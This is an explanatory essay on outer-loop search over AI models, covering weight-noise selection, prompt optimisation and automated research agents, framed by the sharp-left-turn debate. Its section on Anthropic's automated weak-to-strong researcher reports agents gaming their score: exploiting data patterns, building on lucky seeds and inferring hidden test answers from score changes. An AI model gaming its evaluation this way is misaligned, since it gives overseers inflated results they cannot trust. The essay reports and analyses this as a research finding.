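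Pope was arguing against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and existing alignment methods stop working. People who expect this often cite humans, whose abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope answers that this happened because learning within lifetimes involved billions of times more optimization than the evolution of the genome, and almost all the results of that learning were lost. AI developers instead use most of their computation on one large training run and relatively little on outer searches over architectures and settings. For GPT-4, OpenAI did the tuning on much smaller models, some of which used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

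Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the conclusion in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asks why the inner process would need a billionfold advantage, when being better than the outer one at the optimization that matters might be enough. He also doesn't see why developers would have to create the inner process deliberately, as Pope's list of conditions requires. He adds that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily for millions of years, people would reasonably have become less worried about sudden jumps in AI, so the jump that did happen must count as some evidence.

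In a comment on the response, Pope said that his conditions described only a repeat of the human mechanism, not every way an inner process could go wrong. He argued that evolution's two-level structure made a jump almost certain whether or not optimization processes in general are prone to jumps, so observing one is not evidence either way. His argument is correct if he has the mechanism right, but the less certain the mechanism is, the more Mowshowitz's point about evidence counts.

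Jan Kulveit, another critic, doubts that anyone understands the mechanism well enough. Many animals pass on information outside their genes, for example by teaching, imitating, or altering their surroundings as beavers do with dams, so information was getting around the genetic bottleneck long before humans appeared. A particular discovery, such as symbolic language, may have set humans apart, and not simply a wider channel between generations. Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits gives human ancestors a large advantage. They might have had ample capacity to transmit the string for ages before anyone came across it. A possible answer is that the older channels were already full, so they gave each generation a fixed benefit, whereas human culture could keep growing.

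Kulveit's example matters for outer loops whichever account of human history is right, because a short discovery can start a process that gathers far more information than the discovery contains. In a pipeline, the discovery might be a setting that saves notes from one task for the next. An outer loop could find this setting with one bit of selection, and the notes could then accumulate for as long as the pipeline runs.

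The comparison with evolution has become harder to apply since reasoning models began to write long chains of thought before answering. One commenter on Pope's post asked whether the chain of thought is a new inner process that does much more optimization than the outer one. Another replied that gradient training can respond to what a chain of thought contains, while evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its weights after each chain of thought ends, so it does not start from scratch as a newborn animal does. An outer loop that receives only final scores is like evolution in that it gets no information about what happened inside a run.

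In many hyperparameter sweeps, each candidate is a learner. Choosing the best of 100 training runs applies at most 6.6 bits of selection, but each run may absorb billions of bits from its data. Suppose the sweep covers eight learning rates, and a planner forms in the network at only one of them and gives that run the best score. Three bits of selection are then enough to produce a pipeline with a planner that nobody designed, because gradient training built the planner.

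## Selection among abilities and designs that already exist

Three bits can pick out a planner among eight training runs because one of the runs has already produced it. Likewise, if one candidate in fifteen already shows a behaviour, choosing that candidate takes log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits, whether the behaviour is writing in capital letters or solving equations. Describing the behaviour from scratch might take billions of bits, but the outer loop only has to select a candidate by its score. The loop's reach therefore depends mostly on how often useful behaviour turns up among its candidates.

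### Random changes to pretrained weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured this for language models that had finished pretraining, the long first stage of next-token training. Their program, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores every copy on the same 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. On a new question, each of the 50 gives an answer, and RandOpt returns the most common one. RandOpt computes no derivatives, and unlike evolution strategies, it doesn't use the scores to choose new weights to try.

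The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent. All the training methods used about the same amount of computation. The last column shows results for evolution strategies with 50 votes per question, the same number as RandOpt.

| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt | Evolution strategies with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
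| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, chemistry | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |

RandOpt did well with the larger models on arithmetic, but it scored below PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the smallest model and on the chemistry task. The comparison with PPO and GRPO also gives RandOpt an advantage, because it answers each question 50 times and they answer once. When Gan and Isola used voting with the other methods too, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3.

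Good copies were much more common with larger models. The share of 500 noisy copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% with half a billion weights to 64% with 32 billion. On Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. If none of 500 copies succeeds, the true share is probably below 0.6%, so finding a good copy takes at least about seven bits of selection, compared with less than one bit at 64%. Gan and Isola compare the small models to a haystack with a needle in it and the large ones to a thicket of specialists. They call them specialists because a copy that improves on one task tends to get worse at others.

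A toy experiment suggests where the thicket comes from. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then made 1,000 random changes to its weights and looked for versions that continued a straight line well. When the network was untrained, none of the changes helped. After training on straight lines alone, it was already almost perfect, so the changes brought no gain. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, it did not reliably identify which kind of curve it was given, and some of the random changes shifted it towards lines. Similarly, RandOpt scored near zero at every model size when it started from language models with no pretraining.

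Selection contributed little to the result. A copy drawn from the 50 survivors is at most 100 times as likely to have any given property as a copy drawn from the noise, which is a max-divergence of 6.6 bits. That is well within the dozens of bits that Byrnes allowed a slow outer loop. Even specifying the whole group of 50 takes only about 400 bits.

Some of the gains were also shallow. In one run on GSM8K with the 3-billion-weight model, RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

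### How much voting explains

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubted that they came from specialists among the nearby weights. Adding noise throughout OLMo-3 and voting raised its accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single component of the first block gave at least 85% of that gain.

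Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the logits instead. A logit is the number a language model gives each token in its vocabulary in its last step, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. For each candidate, they added a random amount to each token's logit and kept these amounts the same for every word and every question, which gave the candidate a fixed, slight preference for some tokens over others. Selection and voting worked as before. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in all the weights with the same number of candidates. With 5,000 candidates and the original procedure, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

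Strong models often did not need the selection step either. Sampling answers from the unchanged OLMo-3 and taking the most common one gave 92.1% on Countdown. In Gan and Isola's earlier experiments, voting over samples raised the same model's score only from 64.8% to 66.8%, so this baseline depends heavily on how researchers run it. If the 92.1% figure is right, the gain on Countdown required no bits of selection, because the model's most common answer was usually already correct.

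Selection still helped weaker models, whose random answers are often too unreliable for a vote. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights, voting alone reached at most 34.3% on Countdown, and selecting among noisy copies before voting raised this to 37.4%. On the chemistry task, selection raised the same model's score from at most 6.9% with voting alone to 24.9%, but the selected copies mostly named the most common type of reaction, and always naming it would have scored 31.9%.

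Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and they do not rule out useful structure near the weights of larger models. Their result strengthens the case that search selects among abilities a model already has. When only the logits change, the network does the same computation as before, so it must already have had everything it needed to solve the problem.

### Abilities that random search misses

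An ability can exist in a model and still be hard to find. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) ran a smaller version of the search on 18 models, making 300 randomly changed copies of each. They kept the best 20, or one in fifteen, and tested these on fresh questions. On GSM8K, the search found real improvements in 12 of the 18 models. On average, only a fifth of the kept copies beat the original model on the fresh questions, so most had been selected by luck.

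The search did much worse when it looked for nine specific behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input. It found only eight models that showed any of them, and none that showed the three hardest. Yet gradient training could produce these behaviours with a very small change. Gröger and colleagues trained a "shift adapter", which adds one constant vector to each layer's output, the same for every input. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, it raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching an ordinary LoRA add-on that had over 200 times as many parameters in one of the models. A constant vector can add few new skills, so most of the ability must come from the original network, as the 13-parameter study had also suggested.

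To explain the failures, Gröger and colleagues rotated and rescaled each trained vector to see how far it could move before the behaviour weakened. Some behaviours tolerated much larger changes than others. In the eight models, random search found 17% of the most tolerant quarter of behaviours and none of the least tolerant quarter. A random change works only if it lands in the right region, and 300 draws usually miss a narrow region, whereas gradient training can follow the slope into it.

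Neither method can bring out an ability before pretraining has formed it. In a model with public checkpoints, the shift adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86% after only 9 billion tokens of pretraining. On science questions and several other kinds of task, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens.

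### From selection to training

RandOpt runs 50 models on every question, so Gan and Isola also tried distilling the selected models into one. The 50 models wrote 25,000 answers to 500 training questions, and Gan and Isola then used gradient training to teach the original model to reproduce the answers to the harder questions. This raised the GSM8K accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the 50 models reached by voting.

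The distilled model can serve as the starting point for another search. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a loop that adds noise to copies of a model, selects the best, distils them into one model and repeats. After four rounds, OLMo-3 answered 92.87% of GSM8K questions correctly as a single model. Evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same computation.

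Repeated selection changes the baseline distribution, so improvements can accumulate, as with the planner's three modules. Suppose noise produces each of two useful habits in one copy in 100 and both together in one copy in 10,000. A single batch of 5,000 copies has a 39% chance of including one with both habits. If each habit raises the score by itself and survives distillation, then distilling the winner from a batch of 500 copies and selecting from a second batch of 500 produces both habits about 99% of the time.

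The *Np* ceiling applies to each batch separately, and the factors multiply across rounds, as they do for repeated quantilizers. Four rounds with a factor of 100 each can therefore make a property 100 million times as likely. Distillation can also do more than copy the winners, because gradient training may combine what different winners do into a model that noise alone would almost never produce. The MIT post describes the distillation step as a reinforcement learning update, with a reward of 1 for answers from selected copies and 0 for those from rejected ones. A single round of selection is an outer loop around a fixed model, but adding distillation after each round makes the procedure a form of training, so limits that assume a fixed baseline no longer hold for it as a whole.

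### Language models as proposers

Random noise has no information about the task, so its useful changes depend on what is common near the model's weights. A language model can use what it knows to write a promising candidate straight away. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses an equation from population genetics that separates these two sources of change. Let *z* be any trait of a candidate, *f* the number of offspring the search gives it, *f̄* the average of *f*, and *z*′ the average trait of its offspring. From one generation to the next,

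change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*) over the selected parents.

The first term is the effect of selection, which favours a trait if candidates with it get more offspring. The second is the effect of the proposer, which may add or remove the trait while writing new candidates. If the proposer makes random mutations, the second term usually works against a useful trait. Harris argues that AI systems designing other AI systems will make strongly directed changes, so the second term can dominate.

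Goal-directed structure can become common even when the scores don't favor it. Suppose planning has no effect on the score, but a language model adds a planner in one of every ten rewrites and never removes one. After ten rounds, 65% of the candidates would contain a planner.

Prompt search with GEPA shows how much such a proposer can do. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pipeline and a simple prompt for each of its language-model steps. GEPA scores this pipeline on a validation set and puts it in a pool, then repeats the following cycle:

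1. It notes which candidates hold the best score on each validation question. It discards any that another candidate beats across the board, and draws one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more questions.
2. It runs the chosen candidate on a few training questions and records each step of the reasoning, any use of tools, and any messages from the grading program, such as a compiler error.
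3. A language model reads these records and the current prompt for one step of the pipeline, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt for that step.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same few questions. If the score improves, the new version enters the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

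Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task and raised the average score from 45.2% to 48.9%. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, 3,936 on average, and reached 54.9%. GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five tasks but lower on AIME, a mathematics competition, where it scored 32% and GRPO scored 38%.

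If every rollout produced only a pass or a fail, GEPA's scores could have carried at most 3,936 bits for an average task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GEPA gained more than twice as much as GRPO from about a sixth of the possible information. It used most of its rollouts for validation, which only helps choose between finished prompts. On one task, GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after six training rollouts, enough for a single rewrite with three questions in each small test.

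The prompts suggest that the rest of the information came from what the language model already knew. For one step of a question-answering pipeline, the original prompt was only an instruction to write a search query, given the question and a summary of the first documents. GEPA's version added that the first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about, and that the second query should look for the missing, related document instead of rephrasing the question. A short list of scores could not specify that advice, but a language model can work it out from a few failed attempts because it already understands what a search query is for.

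The scores still mattered. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the same proposer but always rewrote the candidate with the highest average score, the gain over four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The search used up its budget rewriting one early success.

### A simpler agent

GEPA's pool and its rule for choosing parents may not be necessary if the proposer is good enough. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a single language-model agent called ReAPO. The agent runs the pipeline on the training questions, examines up to 15 of the worst results, decides which prompt caused them and rewrites it. It usually does this for five rounds, reverting to an earlier version if the score drops, and returns the prompts with the best training score. All the researchers work for UiPath, which sells agent software.

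On six public benchmarks, GEPA used 2.5 to 7.8 times as many rollouts as ReAPO. With GPT-4.1 Mini writing the prompts, the two methods scored similarly on five benchmarks, and GEPA scored slightly higher on the sixth. With the stronger GPT-5 writing them, ReAPO was clearly ahead on three. Choosing the best of six prompt versions provides at most 2.6 bits of selection, so nearly all of the improvement must come from how the agent writes the versions.

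An agent that keeps only a single lineage of prompts can get stuck with an early mistake. On an insurance task, ReAPO added an instruction to give answers as plain text instead of using the required submission tool, which left some answers ungraded. Every later version inherited the instruction, and ReAPO scored 80.2% to GEPA's 90.3%.

Dumitrescu and colleagues also ran ReAPO with only the average score from each round, hiding the individual results and the records of what the pipeline had done. The table compares the two versions. GPT-4.1 Mini runs the pipeline in every row, and GPT-5 writes the prompts in every row except the first.

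| Task | Original prompt | Average scores only | Scores and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Mini as proposer | 39.3% | 39.3% | 68.5% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 as proposer | 39.3% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Database queries | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Insurance claims | 66.6% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Meeting scheduling | 51.4% | 36.1% | 71.1% |
| Customer support | 79.8% | 72.3% | 76.3% |

In the HotpotQA rows, both proposers received only average scores, yet GPT-5 gained 27.5 points and GPT-4.1 Mini gained nothing. Six averages, each over at most 500 questions, carry at most 54 bits for either proposer, so the difference must come from what GPT-5 had already learned about answering such questions. Dumitrescu and colleagues suspect that its training data included similar benchmarks.

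In meeting scheduling, GPT-5's prompts scored 20 points above the original prompt when it had the records and 15 points below when it didn't. The company's scheduling rules are unlikely to be in any training data, so GPT-5 had to read about the failures to learn what to fix. A count of bits in the scores leaves out both GPT-5's prior knowledge and what it reads in the records.

Some researchers call written feedback a "textual gradient" because it suggests a direction for the next change. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that methods built on this analogy often improve performance, but that the analogy does not accurately explain how they behave. Detailed feedback is therefore not enough reason to assume that prompt search is as efficient as optimization with real gradients.

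### Research ideas as candidates

The candidates in an outer loop can also be whole research methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a loop that Anthropic researchers built in 2026 to study weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed, where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as it would have after training on correct labels.

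Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel. Each proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and sent predictions to a server that returned the score. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

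People still shaped what the agents proposed. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. Selection can achieve little when the candidates are nearly the same, however many there are.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates how good the methods are. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set worked as a validation set, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. On new datasets, the best method worked for both mathematics and programming, while another worked only for mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, it improved results by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly.

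The agents also raised their scores in ways that nobody on the team predicted. They found accidental patterns in the data that revealed likely answers, and they tried many random seeds and built on the lucky ones. Some worked out a few of the test answers by watching how the score moved when they changed a prediction, and some checked programming answers by running the code instead of learning from the weak teacher. The counting bound explains why limiting submissions helped so little. Each score can reveal something about the hidden answers, and the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. Only a limit of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed the behaviour.

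Wen and colleagues argue that a search using only scores would waste much of what the agents learn. If a training run fails because its gradients grow out of control, evolutionary search receives only a bad score and may discard the whole idea, while an agent can read the training log, change a setting and try again. They base this argument on their experience during development, not on a full-scale comparison.

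The agents in this loop already form hypotheses, compare possible experiments and choose between them. The proposer therefore contains goal-directed structure before the loop makes its first selection.

### Scrambled scores

An experiment could separate the contribution of the scores from that of the proposer. Researchers would run the same loop twice with the same proposer and budget, but in the second run they would shuffle the scores among the candidates before the loop uses them, so the scores no longer indicate which candidates are good. They would then test both winners on fresh questions. If the normal run gained 10 points and the shuffled run gained 8, the proposer could achieve most of the improvement without useful scores. The shuffled run is also close to the random-score search that serves as the baseline for the counting bound, so repeating it many times would show how often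 that baseline produces a planner.

For a method like GEPA, the experiment would need versions without the records as well as versions with shuffled scores, because an error message reveals a failure regardless of the score. Shuffled scores can also make the loop discard good candidates. Comparing the winners with the proposer's first draft would help show whether that had happened.

In the closest published experiment, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*) asked language models to choose which genes to disrupt or which molecules to test, based on the results of earlier choices. Randomly shuffling those results did not affect performance, so the models seemed to rely entirely on what they already knew. Standard statistical methods consistently did better.

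More recent results are mixed. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) also had language models choose genes in successive rounds. Hiding which earlier choices had succeeded made every model tested do worse, so these models did use the feedback. Hiding results is slightly different from shuffling them, which misleads the model as well as removing information. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found no detectable difference in ranking accuracy between a language model's edits to a prediction system and random edits, across 36 sets of laboratory measurements. Giving the language model a single score instead of a detailed report also changed almost nothing. The study does not claim to show that the methods are equivalent.

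Selection by score helped more in experiments with program search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used a language model to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each run allowed 64 proposals, either as independent drafts or in an evolutionary loop that built on the highest-scoring programs. Independent drafting gained little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary loop kept improving. *EvoOtter* (2026), which evolves tests that reproduce software bugs, compared three ways of choosing which tests to keep. Choosing by score gave the best final result, and choosing at random did slightly better than asking a language model to choose.

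Scores can also affect the result without being fed back to the proposer. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) looks for equations that fit scientific data. It asks a language model once for independent proposals, breaks them into terms, and searches systematically for the best combination. A weak proposer and a strong one finished within four points of each other, because both had supplied the right terms and the search handled much of the rest. The approach requires terms that can be added together, which prompts and programs seldom have.

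Nobody seems to have published a run of GEPA or a similar prompt search with scrambled scores. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Dumitrescu and colleagues, which kept the scores and removed the records. It shows that GPT-5 can improve performance on a familiar task with very little feedback, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 needed the six average scores.
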